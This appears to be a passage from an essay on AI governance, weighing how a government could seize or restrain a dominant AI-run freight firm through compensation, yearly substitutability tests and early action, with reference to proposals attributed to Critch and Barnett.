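### Keeping opposition small

A government could weaken this opposition by compensating the people a seizure would hurt. Paying shareholders the full $10 billion would remove most of their complaint. Replacing the truckers' lost income for two years would cost $300 million, or 3% of the firm's price. Compensation works less well as dependence grows, because money doesn't help a town that has no other way to get food delivered. In Critch's version 1c, no payment would persuade people to give up the companies that keep them alive.

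The government could deal with that problem if it were able to keep the service running. Officials could require large AI-run firms to pass a yearly test proving that a substitute could take over their work. A firm might pass by sending a tenth of its bookings through a rival for a week. Officials would also learn from the test how dependent customers had become.

Acting early would be cheaper. If the freight firm had doubled in size every year, three years ago it would have had 375,000 customers and, at the same ratio of price to revenue, a value of $1.25 billion. Fewer people would have been there to object, but the government would also have had less evidence that the firm was dangerous, and a judge might have thrown the case out. Barnett recommends acting early anyway, because nobody knows where the point of no return is and governments may recognize it only after passing it. His proposals,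 such as tracking AI chips and requiring companies to report on their systems' abilities, are far milder than seizure, which would be much harder to justify on weak evidence.

Public dislike of AI could also help a government, since legislators who fear voters more than donors would be more willing to approve a seizure. But people can resent an industry and still rely on it. Someone who voted against a local data center in November may have bought groceries that week from a shop whose deliveries were booked by an AI system. Few people would know they depended on the freight firm until officials shut it down, and they might then blame the government for the empty shelves.
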